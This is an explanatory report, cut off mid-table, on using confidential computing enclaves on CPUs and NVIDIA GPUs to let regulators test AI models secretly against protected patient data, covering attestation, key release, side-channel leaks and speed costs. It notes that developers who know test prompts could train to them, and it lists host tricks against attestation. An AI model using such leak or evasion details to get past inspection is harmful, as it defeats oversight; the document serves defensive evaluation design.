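# Confidential computing enclaves for AI models and data, and their use for regulatory inspection

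## What an enclave is and why inspectors want one

Confidential computing processes data on a machine whose operator should not be able to read that data. The processor creates an isolated environment called an enclave (or trusted execution environment, TEE), blocks the operator from accessing its memory, and can prove to a remote party which program is running inside. Cloud companies sell the technology to customers who don't want the companies to see their data. Researchers and at least one government institute have also tried using it to inspect AI systems.

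Suppose a health regulator has to test a company's medical language model. The regulator wants to keep its test prompts secret, because a company that knows them can train its model to answer them. It also has to compare the model's advice with what happened to real patients, but a hospital in another country holds the patient records, and the law there does not let them leave national control. The company will not give anyone a copy of its model. Yet the test can only run if the model, the prompts and the records are all on one machine.

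The developer in this case is the company that trained the model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The inspector is the regulator, or an auditor or public institute that tests on its behalf. The hospital is the data holder. The host, usually a cloud provider, operates the physical machine and its management software. The chip maker, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, designed the processor and vouches for it. Each of these parties is subject to a state that can compel it to act, and these states may differ.

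### Why the host can normally read everything

Ordinary encryption works well for data at rest on a disk and data in transit over a network, but it is harder to protect data in use, which sits in a machine's working memory while a processor computes on it. A processor cannot normally do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so software has to decrypt both the model's weights and the prompt into memory before the model can answer. On a rented machine, the host's management software allocates memory to each customer's program and can read all of it. An administrator who takes a snapshot of the running machine gets the prompts, the weights and the keys that unlock the disk, and the customer has little protection against this beyond the contract.

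According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an enclave protects data and code even if an attacker has taken over the operating system, because an encryption engine encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists two further elements for AI: hardware-rooted proof of what code is running, and narrow input and output channels so that data cannot leak, whether accidentally or deliberately.

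Proof of what program is loaded in the enclave matters as much as the encryption, because a developer needs to know this before sending it the weights. As the software loads, the hardware records a cryptographic hash of it, called a measurement. Remote attestation is a signed report of the hardware and its measurements that a distant party can check. The signature depends on a root of trust, which consists of a secret built into the chip and the manufacturer's certificate for it. If even one byte of the program differs from what the developer expects, the hash will differ too, and the developer can refuse to send the weights. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold.

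In AI governance, "attestation" can more loosely mean an assurance about a model's fairness or performance, which is how RAND uses it. Remote attestation identifies a program on a chip but gives no assurance about the program's quality.

### Location, keys and jurisdiction

Lawful access is access to systems or data that an authority obtains under a legal power, such as a regulator's power to demand a test. Compelled access is disclosure that a court or government orders a company to make, wherever the data is stored. Sovereign data is data that a state, or an institution under its law, requires to stay under its own legal and technical control. The same order can be lawful access in the country that issues it and a violation of what sovereign data rules are meant to protect in the country where the data is stored.

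Control over data depends on where it is stored, who holds the encryption keys and whose law applies. Suppose the hospital keeps its records in a data centre in its own city, run by the local subsidiary of a foreign cloud company. If the cloud company also manages the keys, a foreign-owned firm can decrypt the records even though they are stored domestically. If the hospital keeps the keys, the host has only encrypted data on its disks, but the keys have to enter the machine's memory when someone processes the records. In either case, the parent company's home state may be able to order it to produce whatever it can reach. An enclave narrows the set of people who can get at the keys during processing, but it doesn't change where the data is stored or whose law applies.

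### From SGX to the H100

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), on the market since 2015, protected part of a single program. A programmer had to split an application, put the sensitive part in the enclave and treat the operating system outside as hostile. The first SGX processors reserved 128 megabytes for enclaves, which is enough for handling a cryptographic key but far too little for a large language model. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight.

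AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX draw the boundary around a whole virtual machine, the software imitation of a computer that cloud customers rent. Customers can move existing software into such a confidential virtual machine with few changes, but the trusted computing base is larger because it includes an entire operating system.

Enclaves still did not cover the graphics processors (GPUs) on which AI models run. NVIDIA's engineers started from a feature that stops people copying films out of a GPU's memory during playback. They built a partial confidential mode for the Ampere generation of chips and a full one for the H100, which NVIDIA opened to early users in July 2023. The H100 works with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, includes the H100's Hopper generation and the later Blackwell chips among the hardware that supports confidential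 computing.

Running a model in an enclave slows it only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that encrypting the link between processor and GPU slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7 percent and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. The slowdown is smaller for larger models because they do more computing for each byte that crosses the link. The survey also reports that designers have pursued very low overhead even where it meant giving up resistance to physical attack.

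### The mutual-secrecy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the regulator's difficulty an exact form. Write P_M for the information the model owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E for the information the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same sets with the roles exchanged. A mutual privacy problem exists when

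P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

that is, when each side needs something the other wants to hide. The developer may want to hide weights, architecture, training data and even which version of the model is under test. The evaluator may want to hide its questions, its methods and its scoring.

Bucknall and colleagues grant that a developer may have no explicit need to read the evaluator's test questions, but it does want assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and protects what it sees. Their definition counts such assurances as information. The easy way for the developer to get them is to watch the evaluator. An enclave gives the developer less reason to watch, because it lets the developer check in advance what the test program can do. A test in which the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the test is called a double-blind evaluation. Involving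 a hospital means satisfying three pairs of parties instead of one, and a foreign law determines part of what the hospital must keep private.

Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a warning about tests that the tested party knows too well. Software in its cars recognised the American emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other inputs, and changed how the emission controls worked. AI developers would not need software to detect a test, because they usually know when someone is testing their model and they control the system throughout.

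Letting the developer see more of an evaluation may improve it. After reading an outside evaluator's final report on one of its models, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the evaluator find more worrying behaviour had it known the method. Bucknall and colleagues argue that giving evaluators deeper access would bring many of the same benefits, and that independence may be worth having evaluators rediscover some of what the developer already knows. For a regulator, whose findings may go against the company, deeper access with independence seems the right choice.

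### Inspecting without an enclave

Outside evaluators commonly work through the developer's programming interface, or API. This costs little and keeps the weights with the developer, but every prompt goes to a machine the developer controls. Some developers offer not to retain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues find it unclear whether an evaluator could verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. The evaluator also sees little beyond the model's answers and cannot independently check whether customers get the same model. In the hospital's case, the API would also send patient records directly to the developer.

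If the developer hands over the weights instead, the inspector can test in private and look inside the model, but the developer loses control of something that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train. Anyone who breaks into the regulator, or can compel it to share the model, gets the model too. Bucknall and colleagues worry that a badly drafted legal duty to submit to evaluation could expose models in this way.

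A visit to the developer's premises keeps the weights in the building, but the inspector's prompts still run on the developer's servers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists long legal agreements, access to a secure facility, and tight limits on what researchers may ask as the usual burdens of outside research. Harack adds that people remember what they see, whereas all sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it passes on only what the job requires. However, code approved in advance can't follow a hunch as a human inspector can.

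Researchers can also send their code to a company instead of working on site. Beers and Toner describe a project in which the video platform Dailymotion loaded its data onto a secure server running tools from the nonprofit OpenMined. Outside researchers wrote their analysis code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code before running it on the real records. The researchers found that the recommendation system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, and they never saw the underlying data. But because Dailymotion read all the code and could have refused to run it, this arrangement is a poor fit for a regulator that needs to keep its prompts secret from the company.

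### What cryptography can do alone

Three families of cryptographic methods offer protection without a trusted chip.

With homomorphic encryption, a server computes on data it cannot decrypt. The inspector would encrypt the prompt, the developer would run the model on the encrypted version, and only the inspector could decrypt the answer. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, ran all the layers of Llama 3 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on a 128-token input (a token is a word or part of one) in 366.4 seconds on one H100. An earlier design took four and a half times as long on the same hardware. At the faster speed, a thousand such prompts would still occupy the GPU for more than four days, and each pass yields at most one token of the answer. The method hides the prompt but not the weights, which the server holds unencrypted, so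 it does not protect the weights of a developer who rents its machines. The security argument also assumes that the server follows the protocol, so an inspector could not tell if the developer ran a different model.

Multi-party computation splits each secret number x into two random-looking shares, with x = x₀ + x₁ modulo 2ⁿ, and gives one share to each of two servers, which compute together without either learning x. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) does this 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than the best comparable system. It treats the model as public by default and requires that the two servers do not collude. That condition is awkward for sovereign data because a state able to compel both operators could recombine the shares.

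Other protocols of these two kinds hide both weights and prompts, but they need even more computing or communication. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and found that the largest model under conventional protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters, while production models exceed a trillion. For a model of about 70 billion parameters, they project minutes to hours of computing per token and terabytes of communication for the one-time set-up. These projections are rough, since published results allow a direct comparison for only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems. But an inspection needs many thousands of tokens, so it would be impractical even if the true figures were ten times lower.

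Zero-knowledge proofs, by contrast, let a provider make a public cryptographic commitment to a model and then prove that this model produced a particular reply, without revealing the weights. They do not hide the prompt from the provider, who has to run the model on it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that with a 400-billion-parameter model it runs at about 110 tokens a second on one H100, at roughly 72 times the cost per GPU of ordinary serving, or 94 times at the heaviest load. Checking one proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.

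In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports a system whose proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself for models of around 30 billion parameters. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore intends the system for open models.

A more basic objection, from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), is that proofs of this type cover a copy of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, while providers serve the floating-point original. In Solberg's tests on a standard text set, the converted model's first choice of next token matched the original's at only 86.3 percent of positions. Song proposes checking random samples of the original computation instead, but at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass.

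### What an enclave asks in return

An enclave runs the ordinary model at close to its usual speed, and it can hold the prompts, the weights and the records at once. The UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined have tried a two-party version. Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the questions were in place, and that Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions. The trial put no secrets at risk, since the partners used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. Beers and Toner think the remaining work is mostly engineering. Bucknall and colleagues are less enthusiastic about the demonstration, noting that it covered only benchmark questions and that the evaluator learned the model's architecture.

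The inspector, the developer and the hospital would all have to trust the hardware. According to Song, attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's root keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing and power use. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not assume it is adequate for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined great power. The hospital's records fit neither category well, because they are not state secrets, but the law on them is meant to keep out foreign states, among others.

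## Building a protected environment across CPU and GPU

A language model's arithmetic runs on a GPU, but the program that loads the model runs on the main processor (CPU), and the data usually pass through the CPU's memory before reaching the GPU. An enclave for AI therefore has to cover both chips, which often come from different makers, and the PCIe bus between them. The machine's operator controls that bus and can attach a device that records its traffic.

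In the medical example, the weights start out encrypted in cloud storage and the test prompts on the regulator's computer. Both have to reach the GPU in readable form, and the answers have to get back to the regulator, without the host reading anything on the way.

### Preparing the weights and the program

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, gives a reference design for running a model this way. The design consists of the inference service, a procedure for preparing the model, and a separate environment for building the enclave's software.

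The developer encrypts the finished weights and the description of the architecture, and can then store the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. Commonly, a data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, held in a key management service, encrypts the data key. Someone who steals the file and the encrypted data key still needs the service's permission to decrypt them.

This protection begins only when the developer encrypts the weights. Training normally takes place outside an enclave, so unencrypted copies exist beforehand, and anyone who obtained an old unencrypted backup could bypass the protection. For models whose theft would be most dangerous, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying such copies immediately or training the models inside an enclave from the start.

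The program in the enclave is a generic loader that receives weights and prompts after it starts. It must contain no secrets, because anyone with the file can reverse-engineer it. The same loader can serve many models, so the regulator, the developer and the hospital could agree on one program and reuse it for the next test.

All the parties need to read the program's source code, but that is not enough, since the compiled program may differ from the source. If the developer compiles it, the regulator cannot rule out an extra function that copies out the prompts. If the host compiles it, the developer has the same worry about the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source separately and checks that the results match.

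The build environment needs protection because an attacker who controls it can put code inside the enclave, the only place where everything is readable. A 2016 security talk showed that some enclave build tools came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise starting from an empty software image and adding only the libraries the loader needs.

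### Starting the two chips

The host starts the confidential virtual machine, and the CPU then separates it from the rest of the computer. In Intel's TDX, a software module sits between the host and the virtual machine. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, TDX isolates the virtual machine's registers and encrypts its memory. The encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller uses a different temporary key for each confidential virtual machine. The host can still switch the virtual machine off, but if it copies the machine's memory, it gets ciphertext.

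The memory key does not protect against someone who can log in to the virtual machine. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that many clouds deploy programs with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine. Their system, EnclaveX, gives keys to an application only after checking that application separately, and it disables the tools that copy out memory. The extra check takes about 0.015 seconds, on top of 1.16 seconds for checking the CPU and GPU. An inspection should include similar safeguards, since a cloud company's staff may well administer both the software and the hardware.

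The GPU starts separately. Its firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, is a target because the host can try to replace it. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together the H100's start-up sequence from patents, forum posts, source code and their own experiments. A small security processor starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of a second processor, which manages the GPU. The second processor then checks and starts a third, SEC2, which handles several of the protection functions. NVIDIA has not published the details of this last step, so the team had to infer how the check works.

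This sequence is called secure boot. A valid signature shows that the firmware came from NVIDIA, but old firmware with a known flaw also has a valid signature. So before the enclave uses the GPU, it also checks a signed report of the GPU's firmware versions and settings.

Ordinarily the host can access a GPU's memory and can read and change its control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings. Confidential mode turns on a firewall that blocks the host from most of the registers and a large part of the memory (for example, 90 percent). The blocked memory is called the compute protected region. The copy engines, which are dedicated hardware on the GPU, encrypt data leaving this region and decrypt data entering it. Once a program on the GPU has used the protected region, the hardware stops the program from accessing memory outside the region.

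The virtual machine and the GPU also need keys to communicate with each other. The NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine sets up a session under a standard called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). A Diffie-Hellman exchange then gives the two sides a shared secret without sending it over the bus. On the H100, they derive 44 session keys from this secret. Thirty-two of these belong to the eight copy engines, which each have one key per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system.

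### Releasing the key to the weights

Once both chips are in protected mode, the enclave can request the data key, which decrypts the weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed report. It sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key service. The service checks the report, decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The host relays these messages but doesn't have the private key needed to decrypt them.

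The developer can keep the key service in one of three places. The cloud provider's own key service is the easiest option, because some of these services can already check an enclave's report. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the access policy and decrypt the weights. The developer also has to trust the cloud provider.

A service on the developer's own machine removes this weakness, but the developer must then secure a connection over an outside network and write code that checks the reports correctly. The last option is to run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this. This design is hard to build on some current systems because the enclave has no permanent storage for the key.

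The hospital needs a key service too, for the patient records. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design lets a data owner set a policy under which only the approved enclave can decrypt its data. For sovereign data, it seems better to run the service on the hospital's own premises than in a foreign company's cloud, despite the extra engineering, because the cloud company might be able to change that policy. The hospital could also keep the service offline except during the agreed test, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for high-risk weights.

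### Across the bus and back

An H100 cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, even after the two have agreed on keys. Data instead pass through what NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, a staging buffer in shared memory that the host can also read.

The enclave copies the encrypted weight file into the virtual machine and decrypts it there with the data key. It then encrypts the weights again with a session key and puts them in the staging buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches them, checks that nobody has changed them, and decrypts them into the protected region. The host can read only ciphertext in the buffer and on the bus.

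Because the CPU handles readable weights on their way to the GPU, the trusted computing base includes both the CPU maker's protections and NVIDIA's. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the AI chip can decrypt the data, and the CPU passes on a file it cannot read. This would need one enclave instead of two.

The regulator encrypts its prompts before sending them, using a public key from the enclave's report. In a simpler arrangement, the cloud provider decrypts the prompts and forwards them to the enclave, but this would ruin a secret test because the provider could read them. Inside the virtual machine, the prompts take the same route as the weights. The GPU runs the model, encrypts the answer with the key for outgoing traffic and puts it in the buffer. The virtual machine decrypts the answer and can either score it itself or encrypt it for the regulator.

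*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how the encryption defends against an attacker who records or alters messages. The encryption combines each key with a 96-bit value that changes for every message, so the same prompt sent twice produces different ciphertext. Both ends count the messages, so an old message fails the check if it is sent again. A tag on each message reveals any alteration.

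These values eventually run out, and heavy use of one key helps an attacker who is collecting ciphertext, so a long-running system has to replace its keys. As of its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) did not support key replacement for the Blackwell B200 or for groups of Hopper GPUs, and it told users of the Hopper groups to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. Restarting is awkward for a public service but easy between two batches of a test.

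The GPU's memory must be wiped when the work is done, because the host can detach a GPU from one customer's virtual machine and attach it to another's, and model weights could still be in memory. The SEC2 processor therefore deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before that memory becomes visible on the bus again. The driver signs its wiping commands, so the host cannot alter them without detection.

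### Readable data in GPU memory

While the model runs, the weights, prompts and patient records are unencrypted in the H100's memory. The GPU's firewall blocks the host's requests, and the copy engines encrypt any data that leaves. A flaw in the firewall could therefore expose the unencrypted weights. The virtual machine's memory on the CPU side is protected by encryption as well as access control, so someone who copied the contents of the memory chips would get ciphertext.

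NVIDIA left the H100's memory unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the processor. To read it directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues say the design is based on the assumption that this is highly impractical. A regulator has to decide whether that assumption holds against a foreign state. NVIDIA did add memory encryption to the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory is external to the GPU.

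### What the host can still observe

NVIDIA publishes little about how confidential mode works internally. Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, started from the one open part of the system, NVIDIA's kernel driver code. They modified it to log its messages, keys and timings, and ran it in confidential virtual machines with an H100 attached. They also observed the same traffic from the host, and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

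Researchers tested the firewall with a program that tried to read the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. They ran it on one H100 in ordinary mode and another in confidential mode. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the fields returned a value and 80.25 percent returned an error. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values. Some registers must stay open so the host can manage the GPU. Without NVIDIA's documentation, the researchers could not tell what most of the open registers do, and they asked the company to explain them.

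Gu and colleagues found a clearer leak in the message queues between the driver and the GPU's managing processor. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the headers readable, along with a table of the queues' memory addresses. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can find it by stepping through memory one page at a time until a page begins with its own address. The headers include a sequence number and the number of pieces in the message. They say an attacker can infer the type of command with high accuracy when a message has more than one piece, and they recommend encrypting the headers as well.

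Timing also leaked information. The team timed all 4,394 memory transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) between the driver and the managing processor over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because the fixed time needed to send the command made up most of the total. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer could distinguish large transfers from small ones without decrypting anything. Making every transfer take the same time, or adding random delays, would hide the difference.

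None of this revealed a prompt or a model weight to the team. However, most of what they measured was management traffic. The part of NVIDIA's software that sends an AI program's data and instructions to the GPU is closed-source, and the team could see which keys it fetched but had to guess at much of the rest. An inspector cares most about that part, so the study offers only limited reassurance.

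Message sizes could also reveal information about a secret test. A host that sees how much ciphertext enters the enclave before each answer could probably estimate each prompt's length, and a developer working with the host might recognise a published benchmark from the pattern of lengths. The regulator could pad its prompts to a few standard lengths before encrypting them, which would hide most of the pattern and add little overhead.

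Nertney and Mandakolathur list some other channels that confidential mode closes. This mode turns off the GPU's performance counters and hardware debugging port, and limits the server's remote-management system to basic information about the card's health. A developer mode leaves the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so the regulator would notice if the host had used it.

### From one GPU to a rack

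The H100's first confidential mode gave each virtual machine one GPU. Large models need several, which exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. Later software and hardware extended the enclave to multiple GPUs.

| Hardware | GPUs in one enclave | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 and H200, single-GPU mode | 1 | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Does not apply |
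| Hopper H100 and H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted, through a staging buffer; designed for direct access | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, one virtual machine gets all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA left NVLink traffic between the GPUs unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. That traffic includes intermediate results computed from the prompts and the patient records, so someone who tapped the links or the switches might learn about both. Doing so would require physical access to the server, which the host has, or control of a switch.

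Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic between them over NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur described enclaves of up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but according to NVIDIA's release notes for that month, the software still had a temporary limit of one GPU per virtual machine. Support for multiple GPUs has since been added. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the B200 for use in groups, and its *Release Notes* add the B300.

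Blackwell's designers also meant to remove the staging buffer. With direct encrypted access, the GPU reads and writes the virtual machine's private memory itself, and hardware at both ends encrypts the link. This is faster because it avoids copying data in and out of shared memory. Gu and colleagues expect it to be safer too, since programmers no longer have to decide which data to encrypt and so cannot miss any.

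Direct access has been slow to become available because the CPU, the GPU, any switch between them and the operating system must all support it. Intel built it into its Xeon 6 processors and expected host software to support it later. Kardashevskiy, in *PCI/TSM*, was still proposing Linux code for AMD's version in February 2026, and Schambach and colleagues wrote in June that NVIDIA did not yet support either company's version. A regulator that rents a Blackwell server should therefore ask which method the server uses.

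The Rubin generation extends the enclave to a whole rack. NVIDIA says a Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into one security domain and encrypts traffic between CPUs and GPUs, among GPUs and to other devices. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system is in production. These descriptions are NVIDIA's own, and Gu and colleagues' experiments covered only the H100.

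### Models that need more than one server

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it does not fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, but if only 90 percent of that is in the protected region, about 15 gigabytes remain for the prompts and intermediate results, which is too little for testing at any reasonable speed.

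The developer could split the model between two servers, each with its own enclave. The enclaves would have to verify each other and encrypt the traffic between them. But NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes listed confidential mode as incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card move data directly to and from GPU memory. Intermediate results would instead pass from the first GPU through a staging buffer into the first server's virtual machine, over the network to the second server's virtual machine, and through another buffer to the second GPU. Each token would require this transfer at least once, so a test could run, but slowly.

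Storing each parameter in half a byte would shrink the trillion-parameter model to 500 gigabytes, which fits on eight H100s. But rounding the weights can change the model's answers. The regulator would be testing a different model from the one in use, unless the developer also serves the smaller version to customers.

A Vera Rubin rack avoids both problems for a model of this size. NVIDIA lists the rack's total GPU memory as 20.7 terabytes, about 20 times the size of the weights in the example. The regulator may then depend on the few companies that own such racks, and the location of those companies matters for the hospital.

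An inspector may have to rent more hardware than the model needs. NVIDIA's reference design for confidential containers requires every GPU in a server to be in confidential mode, and for multi-GPU work they must all be assigned to one virtual machine, so other customers cannot use the spare GPUs.

NVIDIA also offers a "bare-metal" version that protects the weights from the infrastructure provider when model owners run dedicated machines themselves. In a regulatory test, however, the developer would then operate the machine that receives the secret prompts, so the regulator would need separate proof that the developer cannot read them.

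### Why the speed measurements disagree

NVIDIA says its confidential mode runs at close to full speed. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that turning it on cut throughput, the number of tokens a GPU produces per second, by 1.0 to 7.5 percent. Schambach and colleagues report overheads of 62.8 percent for one request at a time, falling to 35.0 percent for batches of 64. The survey cited earlier, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, put the slowdown below 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Schambach and colleagues also used a Llama model of that size, so model size alone cannot explain the difference.

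Most of the difference probably comes from fixed costs. Each time the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work, confidential mode adds a delay for encryption and checking. If a step takes time *t* without protection and the delay is *c*, the share of throughput lost is

L = c / (t + c).

An illustrative delay of 1 millisecond per step cuts throughput by a third when a step takes 2 milliseconds, but by only about 3 percent when it takes 30 milliseconds. The size of the weights matters little for the bus because they cross it only once, when the model loads.

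The two tests were near opposite ends of this range. Schambach and colleagues ran the small Llama model on one H200, with prompts and answers of 128 tokens each. NVIDIA ran a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, with prompts of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024. Longer prompts reduced the extra wait for the first token in Schambach and colleagues' test too, from 38.3 percent with 32-token prompts to 11.2 percent with 1,024-token prompts.

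Software also made a difference. NVIDIA found that confidential mode could force the GPU to wait while data were copied, so it changed the serving software to let copying and computing overlap again. It also grouped many small pieces of work into one launch. Schambach and colleagues used a different serving system, in a version from early 2025. Their baseline was an ordinary virtual machine, so their figures include the overhead of Intel's TDX on the CPU. NVIDIA says only that its baseline had confidential computing off.

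Larger batches do not always reduce the loss. With 1,024-token prompts, the performance loss NVIDIA reported rose from 2.0 percent at 4 simultaneous requests to 7.5 percent at 128, then fell to 4.6 percent at 256. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and an inspector should time a small sample on the actual machine before booking it for a week.

Schambach and colleagues' percentages are also somewhat ambiguous. They report that the time between tokens rose by 35.2 percent at the low end of their range, which would cut throughput by about 26 percent, yet they give the throughput overhead as 35.0 percent. Their throughput figures may describe the extra time per token rather than the share of output lost. If so, the losses range from about 26 to 39 percent, which is still far more than NVIDIA found.

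Suppose the regulator's test would take 100 GPU-hours without protection, at an assumed price of $4 an hour. If protection reduces throughput by a fraction L, the test takes 100 / (1 − L) hours. At NVIDIA's worst figure, a 7.5 percent loss, that is 108 hours and $432. A loss of 35.0 percent raises it to 154 hours and $615, and a loss of 62.8 percent to 269 hours and $1,075. The regulator would pay at most $675 extra, which is probably less than the cost of one day of an expert's time. FlashProve's zero-knowledge proofs, at about 72 times the ordinary cost, would cost $28,800.

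The regulator can also avoid the worst case by sending its questions in large batches. An expert who questions a small model one prompt at a time cannot do this, but such a session uses few GPU-hours. The losses matter much more to a developer that must serve all its customers from enclaves. At a loss of 35 percent, it would need 54 percent more GPUs to handle the same traffic.

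## Checking an enclave before releasing weights or data

In the medical test, the developer's key service can unlock the weights and the hospital's the patient records. If either service sends its key to the wrong machine, nobody can take the key back. Each service must therefore first verify that the recipient is a genuine enclave that runs the agreed program and has a GPU in confidential mode. All the evidence for this arrives through the host, which the enclave is supposed to keep out.

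The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, has names for the roles in this exchange. The attester, here the confidential virtual machine with its GPU, produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to hand over a secret. The developer and the hospital are relying parties, and so is the regulator, because its test prompts are also secret.

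### The checks in order

The hospital's key service starts by sending the enclave a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The program in the enclave creates a temporary key pair and requests a report from each chip. The GPU puts the nonce in its report. The CPU's report has 64 bytes that the program can fill as it likes. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, suggest filling them with the nonce, a hash of the enclave's public key or, where there is more to include, a hash of a longer document. With a GPU attached, the program could compute

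D = SHA-512(n ‖ K ‖ G),

where n is the nonce, K is the public half of the temporary key pair, G is the GPU's report and ‖ means joining them end to end. SHA-512 is a standard hash function whose output is exactly 64 bytes long. The enclave sends the verifier both reports and K.

The verifier then checks the signatures. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, and the family key signs a certificate for each chip. Asad and colleagues advise keeping a copy of AMD's root certificate in the verifier, because an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded copy with a fake. On Intel machines, a small separate enclave signs the virtual machine's report with a key that Intel has certified.

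The GPU has its own chain of five certificates. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces the chain on an H100, where two certificates come from the GPU and three from the NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver. A valid chain shows that a genuine chip signed the report, as long as nobody has extracted the chip's signing key.

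Chip makers can revoke a certificate if they learn that its key has leaked. AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates, and NVIDIA runs an online service that the verifier queries. The verifier also rejects firmware older than a minimum version.

Next come the measurements. AMD's security processor builds its measurement one memory page at a time as it loads the virtual machine:

dᵢ = SHA-384(dᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pᵢ), aᵢ, tᵢ, vᵢ),

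where pᵢ is the content of page i, aᵢ its address, tᵢ its type and vᵢ its access permissions. Each value includes the one before, so the final value also depends on the order in which the pages load. The verifier compares this final value with the one it expects. It also confirms that debug mode is off, because debug mode on an Intel machine lets the host read the enclave's memory. The GPU's report contains 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with reference files that NVIDIA has signed.

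Finally, the verifier computes D from the nonce it sent and the K and G it received. If the result matches the 64 bytes in the CPU's report, K belongs to the program that the CPU measured. The hospital's key service encrypts the records' decryption key with K and sends it only after this check passes.

### A worked example

Suppose the hospital sends the nonce 58213 and expects a measurement beginning 9c41. The hospital also requires AMD firmware 1.55 or later, the minimum in a server configuration from NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*. A dishonest host tries five tricks to get the key to the patient records.

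| What the host does | What still looks right | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Replays yesterday's reports from an honest session | Signatures, firmware and measurements | The reports contain the nonce 40977 |
| Runs firmware 1.51, which has a known flaw | Signatures, nonce and measurements | The version is below 1.55 |
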